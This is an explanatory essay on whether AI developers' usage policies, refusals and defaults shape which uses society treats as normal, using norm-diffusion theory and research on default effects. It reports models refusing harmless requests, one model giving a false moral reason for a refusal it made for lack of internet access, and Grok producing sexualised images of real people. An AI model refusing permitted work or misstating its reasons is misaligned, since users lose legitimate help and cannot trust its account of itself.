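# How AI developers' defaults shape which uses of AI society treats as normal

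## What defaults and norms are, and how to tell whether one produced the other

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots and image generators publish rules on permitted uses, train the systems to decline certain requests, and choose how a product behaves for someone who has never opened its settings. Researchers disagree about how much these decisions determine which uses of AI society regards as acceptable. People may instead form their judgements in other ways, and the companies may adjust to them.

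Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a leaflet urging the neighbours to vote for a council candidate. In April 2024, developers' written rules differed on whether this was allowed. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found that nine, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned political uses such as campaigning, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. If one product writes the leaflet and another declines, the user who gets the leaflet learns that it can be done, and may take the ease of it as a sign that nobody minds. The user who is refused may have to guess why, because a curt refusal doesn't show whether the company thinks AI campaigning is wrong or only fears bad publicity. Either user might also draw no moral conclusion and simply try a different chatbot next time.

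### Norms, and why heavy use does not prove approval

A norm is a group's shared standard of appropriate behaviour, whose breach draws disapproval. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, who study how states come to share rules of conduct, point out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) that norms leave only indirect evidence, chiefly the stigma that follows a breach and the excuses people offer for it.

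The everyday word "normal" covers two beliefs that psychologists distinguish. A descriptive norm is what people believe most others do, and an injunctive norm is what people believe most others approve of. The two can conflict. For example, a student may be sure that nearly the whole class uses a chatbot for essays and that nearly the whole class considers it cheating.

For this reason Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to govern. In their example, the United States went on using land mines in South Korea but explained why it felt compelled to, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines. A lack of reaction is harder to interpret, because people who follow a thoroughly settled norm provoke none, and neither do people doing something nobody has an opinion about. So when millions of people use an AI feature without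 anyone objecting, they may all approve of it or may never have thought about it.

The terms of AI services show that wide uptake of a default can be poor evidence that people approve of it. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six generative AI services from the standpoint of a consumer in the European Union and, like earlier work, draws attention to the use of customers' data for training by default. Customers must accept the terms before they can use a service, and earlier research found that people understand such terms poorly. Counting the customers whose data is used for training would therefore give a large number but almost no information about how many of them approve.

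### Usage policy, refusal and default

Developers draw their limits at three levels, and each works by a different mechanism.

A usage policy, which many firms call an acceptable use policy, is a developer's written rules on what its AI may be used for. The developer makes it binding by putting it into the terms of service or the model's licence, and enforces it by warning users, capping their queries or closing their accounts. Enforcement works only where the developer can see what people are doing. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released their models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run. A developer has few ways of monitoring a copy on someone else's machine. The licences may also be unenforceable in court, because it is unclear whether copyright covers a model. Klyman expects companies with cautious lawyers to follow such policies, along with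 the many people who had no wish to break them, but doubts that the policies change what the average individual does.

A refusal is an AI system declining a request because its developer trained or configured it to, whereas a usage policy sets rules for the person using the system. Developers commonly produce refusals through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they rated highly. Another method is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. Both methods sometimes go wrong. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which tested several developers' models on deliberately difficult scenarios, reports some clear cases of models refusing harmless requests. The style of refusal also differed by developer. OpenAI's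 o3 refused sensitive requests outright significantly more often than the other models, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to decline more softly and with some explanation.

A default is what a product does when the user has not chosen otherwise, including its settings, its tone and which features are switched on. The user can undo a default, often in one sentence. For example, many developers tune their models to be polite but, as Klyman notes, do not stop users from asking for something rude. Getting round a refusal takes more ingenuity, and users can opt out of a usage policy only by breaking it.

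A model's behaviour can also differ from its developer's written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against the behaviour guidelines that their own developers publish. When each developer's model judged its own responses, Anthropic scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. These scores may be generous, because a model could miss its own mistakes when grading itself. *BMMS* (2026) tested whether models under pressure kept to the rules that developers mark as hard constraints. On the constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 31.7% and the older GPT-4o 41.5%. Two outside models with no connection to the document had lower rates, 22.0% and 23.2%. Tests under pressure exaggerate how often an ordinary user would meet a violation, but these results are still a reason not to assume that customers experience what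 a company's document describes.

Customers do experience the refusal itself, including any reason that comes with it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given: none, inability, company policy, or the wrongness of the request. Most of the models relied mainly on the wrongness of the request. This matters for norms because citing company policy describes the supplier, whereas calling a request harmful passes judgement on the person asking. A safety classifier had already labelled the requests unsafe, though, so moral language is roughly what one would expect, and the result does not show how models would refuse something as mild as the leaflet.

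The reason a model gives for refusing can also be wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a conversation in which a model declined to collect data from a website, saying that doing so "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". In fact, the model couldn't collect the data because it had no internet access. A programmer who believed the reply would have learned a moral rule that OpenAI may never have intended to teach.

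### What developers wrote down, and what they disclosed about enforcement

Klyman's survey of 30 AI developers' written policies, as they stood in the spring of 2024, found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic named 69 of them, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates six. Twenty-six developers named misinformation or disinformation, 21 child sexual abuse material, eight medical advice and four plagiarism. Klyman counted a prohibition only where a developer spelled it out. All 30 also banned unlawful content in general, so the nine that did not mention child sexual abuse material were not allowing it. The survey left out dozens of developers that had no policy.

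Klyman inferred from the prominence of misinformation that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm. Developers wrote the rules without input from users or outside partners. Some copied one another's rules, particularly those that released open models and reused a standard licence, but the larger companies' policies differed a good deal.

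Firms disclosed far less about enforcement than about the rules. An earlier version of Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* reported that, of ten leading developers in 2023, three disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users any justification for enforcement. By 2024, ten of 14 developers disclosed some detail about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a reason. Google disclosed that it had never taken action under its generative AI policy. Some of the improvement came from a change in method, since the researchers relied on public information in 2023 but asked firms to file reports in 2024.

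Since then every large developer has started publishing its list of banned uses, while some have become more open about enforcement and others less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 firms, all of which disclosed their permitted and prohibited uses. On the five questions about usage policies, Anthropic earned every point, OpenAI and xAI three, and Meta two. OpenAI had earlier described how human reviewers and automated classifiers led to warnings, suspensions and bans, but its comparable disclosure in 2025 said only that the model can decline to generate an image. The 2025 index also dropped its questions about appeals and justifications, so it can't show whether users now get better explanations than in 2024.

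Anthropic, by contrast, published numbers. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half of 2025, so about one appeal in thirty succeeded. The ban total isn't a count of forbidden uses, because Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists breaches of the terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported countries as grounds for a ban. Some of the new openness is legally required. Anthropic published its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) because European law requires such reports for certain features of its chatbot.

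A norm exists when other people would think less of someone for what they did, whether or not the AI company noticed. Even perfect enforcement of a company's rules would not amount to a norm, because a ban is a penalty from a supplier and most people never hear of it.

### Four tests

Before concluding that a default, a refusal or a usage policy created a norm, one has to rule out several simpler explanations. Answering four questions can rule out most of them.

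1. Do people approve of the use, or merely engage in it? Usage figures settle only the latter. Better evidence comes from asking people what they and others think of the use, and from watching whether they hide it or make excuses. A person who conceals having used a chatbot has recognised a norm against it, much as the United States did when it explained its mines.

2. Does the judgement last after the default changes? If a developer lifts its ban on campaign leaflets and its users stop objecting to them within the month, they were only going along with the product. Clean cases are rare, because developers often change course in response to public anger or a new law, which can shift people's judgement at the same time.

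3. Does it hold outside the product? Someone who has come to think that AI should not write campaign leaflets ought to object when a rival's chatbot writes one. Someone who knows only that one brand won't do it has learned a fact about the brand. Many people use several assistants with different rules, and Klyman doubts that the average user can absorb which uses each of them disallows.

4. Was the judgement absent before the default? More than 40 of Klyman's 127 categories concern potentially illegal content such as fraud and defamation, which people condemned long before chatbots existed. Similarly, Baidu and DeepSeek took their bans on content that subverts state power directly from Chinese government guidance. In these cases the developer wrote down someone else's rule. This test does the most to separate leading from following, and it is often the hardest to run, because it calls for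 a record of opinion from before the product launched.

A judgement can pass all four tests and still have another cause, such as a scandal that broke in the same month as the product change. Comparing groups of people who met different defaults at the same time helps to rule this out. If a judgement fails the last test, the default did not create the norm, though it may have strengthened it.

People who study whether defaults shape norms hold one of three positions. The first is that defaults set norms, because people take what a product will and won't do as its maker's recommendation, and eventually as the general standard. The second is that norms come from law, professional rules and older moral convictions, independently of what developers allow, and that developers then fit their products to those norms. The third is that a developer's choice has little effect alone and shapes norms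 only when rival companies copy it, users adopt it as their own standard, or lawmakers write it into law.

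## How norms spread and how they weaken

All three positions assume something about how a standard held by a few people comes to bind everyone else. Political scientists have worked this out in detail for governments, and most later writers use or criticize Finnemore and Sikkink's model. In its life cycle, a norm emerges, spreads quickly and finally becomes habit. Different people drive each stage for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one stage may be wrong for another.

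### The life cycle

Norms start with what Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that work to persuade others to adopt a new norm. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what became the Red Cross after his experience of the battle of Solferino in 1859. Military commanders regarded captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant's group had to persuade them otherwise. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very hard to explain what motivates such people without referring to empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from and a persuasive way of describing the problem. Opponents of female genital mutilation, for example, made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision". Sometimes entrepreneurs have to behave badly by the standards of the day, as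 the suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

Persuasion is slow until the tipping point, when enough actors have adopted a norm for the rest to follow quickly. By then governments have usually written the norm into international rules, which settle what counts as a breach. The norm then spreads by imitation and social pressure, in what is called a norm cascade. Early adopters praise, criticise and occasionally punish the others, while campaigners and international organisations monitor who complies. Governments give in for reasons that may have little to do with the norm's merits. They want to look legitimate abroad, which helps them at home, and they want to belong. Their leaders also want other people to think well of them. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore expect governments that are unsure of their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly.

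The last stage is internalisation, when people take a norm for granted and no longer debate it. Few people now discuss whether women should vote, for example. Norms are internalised largely through habit and professional training. Medical or legal training teaches people what to value as well as what to do, and governments then hire the graduates.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement against alcohol did not, although it was a powerful campaign organised by many of the people who also worked for women's suffrage and against slavery. One explanation, from the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, is that norms spread best when they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to injury is short. Norms against drinking did become stronger once people learned that alcohol can harm a fetus.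 Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, doubts that a norm's content explains its success, because he thinks those weapons are no more terrible than others that lack a similar ban.

### Suffrage, land mines and the one-third rule

Finnemore and Sikkink date the campaign for women's votes from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848. According to figures from Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, about one every four years. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years, or more than two a year. The three researchers found that before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without any domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to adopt women's suffrage, ten to twenty years before great powers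 such as the United States and Britain.

Part of the acceleration may have come from new countries, which could put equal voting into a first constitution without overturning an existing rule. Twenty countries were about a third of the world's total in 1930, so there were about sixty countries then. By 1950, 68 countries had adopted women's suffrage, so some of the later adopters were probably new.

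The ban on anti-personnel land mines gained support much faster. By May 1997 about sixty governments, again roughly a third, backed it. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

From cases like these, Finnemore and Sikkink draw a rule of thumb that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them. The rule is weak because scholars identified both thresholds afterwards, when they already knew that a cascade had followed. Finnemore and Sikkink also say that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. A norm that stalled at 40% would be just as consistent with the rule, since the rule is only that tipping below a third is rare.

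They add that some states are critical, meaning that their absence would compromise the norm's purpose. Britain and France both produced land mines, so their decision to back the ban in mid-1997 mattered more than the support of a country with no mines. A state may also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. But a cascade doesn't need every critical state. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

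### Breaches, challengers and the land-mine ban today

The norm life cycle ends with internalisation and has no stage for decline. *How Norms Die*, a 2014 essay on torture and assassination in American security policy, criticises scholars for mostly presuming that norms change in a progressive direction. Researchers have since offered competing accounts of norm erosion, in which an established norm weakens as breaches spread and people stop calling them breaches.

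Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that erosion starts with conduct. Someone breaks the norm, nobody punishes them, and others follow, until people no longer describe the new practice as a violation. Their examples include the norm against hiring mercenaries, which they regard as dead. Ryder McKeown, writing in 2009 about the prohibition of torture, argued that erosion starts with public argument. Revisionists attack the norm openly and bring on a crisis of legitimacy. Even when its defenders win the argument, the norm is weaker because people have seen that it is open to question. Elvira Rosert and Sonja Schirmbeck had similarly argued in 2007 that challengers in public debate can set off a domino effect. The political scientist Carpenter, in *Death to Norms* (2012), finds Panke and Petersohn's explanation much better.

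The two explanations point to different warning signs. If norms weaken when breaches go unpunished, the response to violations is the sign that matters. If norms weaken when people openly challenge them, a politician's speech defending torture could weaken the norm against it even where nobody is tortured. In practice, unpunished breaches and open challenges often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them weakened a norm.

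The ban on land mines is a current example of a norm weakening. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty, citing Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Poland was the last to leave, in February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The remaining members expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered too weak. The members were firmer with Ukraine, which had announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war, and replied that the treaty does not allow this.

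The five withdrawals are a small share of the treaty's membership, which Landmine Monitor (2025) listed as 166 before they took effect. The change in American policy may matter more. The United States never joined, but for decades it largely complied with the treaty. It produced no new mines, used them in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and sent none abroad until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographic limits on their use. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Most of the world still accepts the ban, so the five withdrawals are not a norm cascade in reverse, but they show that governments can abandon a widespread norm when the disadvantages of keeping it grow sharply.

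### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

McKeown's account implies that any public argument about a norm weakens it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, disagree, and they draw a distinction that is useful for thinking about AI. They separate disputes over application, which concern whether or how a norm covers a particular case, from disputes over validity, which concern whether the norm should bind anyone at all. People who argue about application still accept the norm, and their argument often makes it more precise, though it can do harm if it never ends, because people lose track of what the norm requires. If a dispute over validity goes on for long enough, breaches spread and nobody denounces them.

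On this view, breaking a norm need not weaken it. A government that tortures prisoners but claims an exception still treats torture as something that needs an excuse, and so do governments that condemn it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann regard a norm as stable as long as people still recognize violations as violations and compliance stays fairly high.

Their example of healthy argument is the responsibility to protect. In 2005 United Nations members agreed that each state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and that other states, acting through the Security Council, must step in when a state massively fails to do so. Governments have argued about the principle ever since. When Myanmar's military rulers rejected foreign help after a tropical storm, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked it. Other governments refused to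 apply it, and the dispute established that it covers natural disasters only if the government itself is responsible for mass injury to its people. In 2011 the Council authorised force in Libya, and governments then argued over whether protecting civilians had turned into overthrowing the regime. Yet hardly anyone denied that states have the responsibility, and in 2009 the great majority of the General Assembly declined to renegotiate it.

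This evidence is mostly about what governments said. The Council had authorised no intervention in Syria when Deitelhoff and Zimmermann wrote, despite massacres there. Aidan Hehir, a critic of the principle, has called it a great slogan and little else. Whether a norm that everybody endorses and few act on is strong or weak depends on whether one measures endorsement or action. The same problem comes up with AI companies' published principles.

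The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. By the end of the decade no country was hunting whales commercially, partly because the United States threatened to cut off trade and fishing rights. The early disputes were over exceptions, and no one involved in them asked the Commission to drop the ban. Governments and campaigners argued over whether Japan's catches counted as science, and the Makah, a Native American people, sought permission to hunt after a gap of seventy years.

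Governments opposed to whaling had justified the moratorium as a temporary measure while the size of whale populations was uncertain. When evidence later suggested that some populations, such as minke whales, were not endangered, those governments blocked or delayed proposals to reopen hunting. In the 1990s, Norway, Iceland and Japan, joined by several Caribbean and African states, began to argue that countries have a right to use their natural resources sustainably and that Western environmentalists should not decide what other people eat. Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and Iceland in 2006.

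Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame two things for the shift. First, campaigners' sanctions and direct assaults on whaling ships caused a backlash and turned whaling into a matter of principle in countries where it no longer earned much money. Second, no body existed to rule on what the ban covered, and neither side had the three-quarters majority needed to change the rules.

They thought further decay quite likely, but thirteen years later the moratorium is still in place. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that a draft resolution opening a path to commercial hunting failed at the Commission's meeting in Hobart, where Grenada withdrew it on the last day. Three countries still hunt commercially, according to Kämmerer (2026), in *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*. Some thirty years of argument about the ban's validity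 have not ended it, though the three-quarters rule protects it whether or not governments still believe in it.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) supports the distinction over a wider range of cases. It compares whaling and the responsibility to protect with the prohibition of torture, the duty to prosecute grave crimes through the International Criminal Court, and two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers disputed their core claims, and to hold up when challengers disputed their application but not permanently. In the four modern cases, challengers went from disputing a norm's application to disputing its core claims when they thought the institutions' procedures were unfair. In the two historical cases, this shift depended instead on the challengers' relative power.

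A powerful country's challenge to a norm does not always spread further than weaker countries' challenges. *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) compares African governments' challenge to the duty to prosecute with the United States' challenge to the prohibition of torture. The African challenge grew more radical and spread to the wider system of international criminal justice, while the American one did not spread. Lesch and colleagues attribute the difference to hierarchy. The International Criminal Court belongs to a very unequal system, which fed African frustration, whereas the bodies that oversee human rights treaties are less hierarchical. With only two cases, they can't rule out other explanations, such as people being more willing to defend a ban on torture than a duty to prosecute.

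Percy and Sandholtz (2022) dispute these accounts in *Why norms rarely die*, arguing that norms more often become obsolete, give way to other norms or change their content, and that compliance is a poor measure of a norm's strength. Much of the disagreement is about measurement. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, review studies that judge a norm by its legal status, by compliance or by whether governments endorse it, and note that these different measures have often led to competing conclusions. They sort explanations of norm strength and erosion into five families: power and coercion, socialisation and stigma, contestation and crisis, precedent and deviance, and institutions and law. Nobody has yet shown which explanations hold under which conditions.

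### Why critics find the life cycle too linear

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also object to the shape of the life cycle. Finnemore and Sikkink's first stage is full of conflict, but once the norm tips, the conflict nearly vanishes and what remains is bringing stragglers into line. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann attribute this to early researchers having to convince sceptics that norms influenced governments at all, which led them to emphasise stable norms. Antje Wiener, a leading critic, argues that norms are always both stable and changing, since people in each new setting have to work out what a norm means there. By 2016 many scholars had followed her, and *Between Banyans and battle scenes* (Wolff and Zimmermann, 2016) describes a general move from linear ideas of diffusion towards the study of disputes over norms.

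The criticism is fair about what happens after the tipping point, but less fair about the model as a whole. Finnemore and Sikkink say that completing the cycle is not inevitable, and that an established norm becomes the standard against which new ones compete. Disputes over norms can also end in ways other than victory or defeat. In *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, Stimmer (2025) distinguishes the reasons governments give from the conduct they conclude is right, and points out that governments can agree on one, both or neither. Two AI developers could likewise refuse the same request, one because it thinks the act is wrong and the other because its lawyers see a legal risk. Their products would behave the same way until the law changed, when the second developer might start allowing the request.

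### Who adopts an AI norm, and which developers are critical

Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm's spread by counting the governments that adopt it. For AI, one could count the developers that decide what their models decline, the schools, employers and publishers that write their own rules, or members of the public. The choice matters because every AI company could adopt a standard that most people had never heard of, making it a norm among developers but not yet in society.

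Even among developers, whether a norm meets the one-third rule depends on how they are counted. Nine of the 30 companies in Klyman's 2024 survey banned political campaigning, one short of a third. Including the dozens of developers that had no policy would put the share well below that. Weighting the companies by their number of users would probably raise it, since OpenAI was among the nine. The developers that reused a standard licence were imitating others, but no one had to persuade or shame them into it, and a company that copies a clause may not notice when others stop enforcing it.

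The idea of a critical state carries over better, but a single developer's refusal may achieve much less than a single state's. A government that gives up land mines spares the people who would have stepped on them, whatever its neighbours do. A developer that refuses to make fake photographs may prevent very little if another free product makes them just as well. If a norm is meant to stop an act, any developer with a capable, easily available product is critical, and so is anyone who releases a capable model that people can run on their own computers. If it is meant to show people what is acceptable, the famous products matter most, because an obscure program that breaks the norm will not reach enough people to change what they think is normal.

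Moral stature is harder to translate from states to AI developers. The nearest equivalent to Mandela's South Africa might be a company that visibly gave up a lot of revenue rather than allow a use it had refused, since outsiders could then tell that the refusal was sincere.

### A hypothetical case: nine refuse and one does not

Suppose ten developers each have an image generator with 10 million users. Every month, one user in a thousand asks for a realistic photograph of a neighbour being arrested, though no arrest took place. Nine developers refuse. The tenth owns a large social network, and its generator makes the pictures and posts them there.

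Suppose nine of ten AI developers refuse to make a certain kind of picture. Counted by developers, refusal is far beyond any tipping point. But if the ten products receive 100,000 requests a month, spread evenly, 90,000 end in a refusal that only the person asking sees, and 10,000 end in a picture. If 500 people on average see each picture, that makes 5 million views. If a fifth of those refused then try the tenth product, the total rises to 28,000 pictures and 14 million views. Someone scrolling through the network where the pictures are posted could reasonably conclude that everybody makes them, although nine companies in ten forbid it.

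The effect on the norm depends on how the company and others react. The tenth company might call the pictures a fault and block them, while users, rivals and newspapers condemn what happened. Everyone would then be treating it as a breach, and the norm may come out stronger. Or the company might say that the pictures are satire and that a rule against deception was never meant to cover jokes. This dispute over application could end with a clearer rule, such as one that allows labelled cartoons of public figures but never of private neighbours. Or the company might dispute the norm's validity, saying that adults may make any picture they like and that refusing them is censorship. If its audience agrees, its advertisers stay and regulators do nothing, then the other nine have a reason to loosen their own refusals before they lose more users, as Panke and Petersohn would predict.

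The closest real case is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which produced sexualised images of real people. These images clearly harm identifiable victims, so by Keck and Sikkink's reasoning they should provoke a quicker and harsher reaction than fake campaign leaflets would.

### Where the analogy strains

The evidence behind the theory comes from the behaviour of governments. There are nearly two hundred of them, they rarely disappear, and they can shame one another in permanent organisations. There are far fewer leading AI developers, and new ones can arrive within a year. They have no equivalent of the General Assembly in which to argue about what a shared refusal covers. The lack of a forum may matter a good deal, because Panke and Petersohn studied six cases in *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016) and found that challengers contest a norm by breaking it when the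 norm is not embedded in a system of international negotiation. A developer that disagrees with its rivals' refusals can release a model without them.

The theory applies even less directly to ordinary users, though social norms among individuals have their own literature. *Norm strength and norm stability* (Bicchieri and Demo, 2025) distinguishes strong norms, which many people adopt and which greatly influence behaviour, from stable norms, which last. A norm can have one quality without the other, so a refusal that nearly all developers share one year may not be shared the next.

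Companies also have commercial motives. Norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's account act from conviction, while Klyman suspected that some developers wrote their rules with political and reputational risk in mind. Companies can still spread norms. Governments in a norm cascade also act to protect their reputations, and Finnemore and Sikkink mention campaigners who directly targeted McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich containers. But a company that refuses a use of AI because it fears bad publicity will probably allow that use if refusing starts to attract bad publicity, whereas one that has internalised the norm should hesitate.

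The findings on fairness may transfer more readily, though nobody has tested them on chatbots. Governments turned against whole norms when they thought the procedures were unfair. AI developers write their rules without consulting users, and their models sometimes refuse harmless requests, often giving a moral reason. A novelist whom a chatbot refuses to help may first argue that the rule doesn't apply to fiction. After enough refusals, with no one to appeal to, the novelist may decide that the rules themselves are illegitimate, including the ones that protect people.

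The most important difference between a model's refusal and a norm like the mine ban is that the developer restrains someone else. A government that observes the ban restrains itself, and others criticise it if it fails. When a model declines a request, the act never takes place, so neighbours and colleagues see nothing to disapprove of. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann observe that norms often become visible only when someone violates or disputes them. This suggests that a very effective refusal could leave a norm undeveloped, because people never have to say what would be wrong with the act. If a later product allows it, they may have no settled opinion about it. The disapproval would have to come from parents, teachers, courts or the press, and a refusal does not by itself give them a reason to speak.

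## The case that defaults set norms

The case that people take a product's behaviour as a guide to what is acceptable draws on the work of a legal scholar, a sociologist, two writers on decision-making and several philosophers, but no single author has set it out in full.

### From constraint to moral change

*The Law of the Horse*, by the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999), starts with how societies keep pornography from children. Laws ban its sale to them, people shun anyone who breaks that rule, and pornography costs money. Online, children's access also depends on how programmers built the site, since a site that never checks ages lets everyone in. Lessig generalises this into four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture (how a place or system is built). Software can be stricter than law, because a program can make an act impossible while a law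 threatens a penalty afterwards. Harvard Law School's summary of Lessig's later book, *Code version 2.0*, calls code "the most significant form of law" in cyberspace.

This explains how a developer can control what people do, but not how it could change what they approve of. In a passage quoted in *What things regulate?*, Lessig describes norms and architecture as two of four distinct but interdependent constraints, each able to support or oppose the others. In *Demystifying Lessig*, Mayer-Schonberger (2008) objects that Lessig's emphasis on market choices reduces social problems to separate individual decisions and overlooks the process in which norms form.

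In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich argues that designers imagine a user with certain skills, motives and habits, then build an object to suit that person. She calls the result a script. One of her examples is a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for poorer countries. They expected clumsy users, so they fitted non-standard plugs, wires of fixed length and a device that cut the current when the battery ran low. The kit left its owner little to do except switch on the light. Designers who make an email program offer a reply before the user has typed a word likewise assume a user who would rather not write. But Akrich's users did not always follow the script. One electrician, tired of complaints about the cut-offs, wired in a bypass.

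In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made "choice architecture" the common name for how options are presented. A designer can't avoid having an influence, because the options have to appear in some order and something has to happen if nobody chooses. In *Choice architecture 2.0*, Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) recall that Thaler and Sunstein noticed early on that consumers may sense an "implicit endorsement from the default setter", but think that researchers and policymakers then neglected the point.

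Philosophers of technology add that practice can change values. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), by John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, lists ways this happens. A technology can give people new options, make a decision easier or harder, create relationships or shift the burdens and the balance of power within them, and alter how people perceive a situation. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives the example of the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. Once a scan can reveal an abnormality, expectant parents have a decision to make, and a couple who decline the scan may have to explain themselves, even though no one had to persuade them that they owed an explanation.

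On this view, a developer makes some uses easy and others hard, and builds in assumptions about the ordinary user. People treat these choices as advice and follow them so often that departures start to need an excuse. A developer with a very popular product can influence a great many people at once in this way, before most of them have formed an opinion. Whether this works depends on three mechanisms, some better tested than others.

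### Inertia

Suppose an email program rewrites every message with AI unless the user turns the feature off. Most people never open the settings, so most messages go out rewritten. Recipients get used to smooth, polite prose, and after a year or two someone who writes their own messages may seem curt. If colleagues then think less of that person, a norm has formed without anyone arguing for it.

Researchers have often tested the first step of this argument, that defaults change what people choose, but have hardly tested the rest. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out arrangement, in which people get something unless they decline it, with an opt-in one, in which they have to ask. Opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points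 where the choice was yes or no. That is a large effect compared with nudges towards healthy eating, which averaged 0.23 standard deviations.

*Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020) gives several reasons besides effort why people keep defaults. Some have no strong preference and would rather skip the decision. Others treat the default as their starting point, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score each study for how far its design made the default seem recommended, seem like the existing state of affairs, or seem easier to keep. Designs that scored high on either of the first two had larger effects. Ease made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the view that people keep defaults simply out of laziness. This isn't decisive, though, because few of the studies varied ease very much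 and the raters agreed only moderately. In real life, changing a default can take considerable effort. Chile, for example, once required a notarised statement from anyone who wanted to opt out of organ donation.

The later steps face a problem, because adults seem to know that accepting a default reveals little about a person. In *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, Liu, McKenzie and Schachner found that adults infer less about someone's preferences from a default the person kept than from an option the person actively chose. They treat this as sound causal reasoning, since the default is another possible explanation for the choice. Children did not reason this way by the age of eight. So colleagues who know that the email feature comes switched on have little reason to conclude that everyone wanted it. Recipients who don't know may well conclude that, and they often can't tell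 whether AI-written text came from a default.

### Implied endorsement

Implied endorsement is the inference that whoever set a default recommends it. A user sees a preselected option and concludes that somebody chose it because they think users should take it. If the user trusts that person's judgement, the user may adopt the same view.

In 2006, Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested whether people infer a policymaker's views from the default they set. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated their three studies with 602 Americans under a plan registered in advance, and all three results held up. People who were more willing to donate their organs were also more likely to think that others should, and that enrolment should be the default, so a default carries information about whoever chose it. When participants were told only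 which default a policymaker had set for organ donation or retirement plans, they used it to infer what that policymaker preferred and thought others ought to do.

The replication added a condition with no default, where people still formed a view of what the policymaker wanted. They saw having no default as more like a default of not enrolling than a default of enrolling. If this carries over to AI, a product that does something only on request sends a weaker signal than one that does it unasked.

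There is evidence from workplaces too. In one field study that Krijnen and colleagues describe, about a third of employees who had kept their default retirement plan said they did so because they thought it was recommended.

A norm concerns what people other than the default-setter think. *Doing good by doing nothing?* (Everett, Caviola and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments that link defaults to norms. In one, 177 Americans earned 50 cents for an online task and were then offered a 50-cent bonus, to keep or to give to an anti-poverty charity. For half of them the stated default was that the money went to charity, and for the other half that they kept it. Both groups had to click to confirm. In the charity-default group 35% gave, against 20% in the other. That group also guessed that more participants would give (50% against 38%), a descriptive norm, and agreed more strongly that most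 people think others should give (5.0 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale), an injunctive norm.

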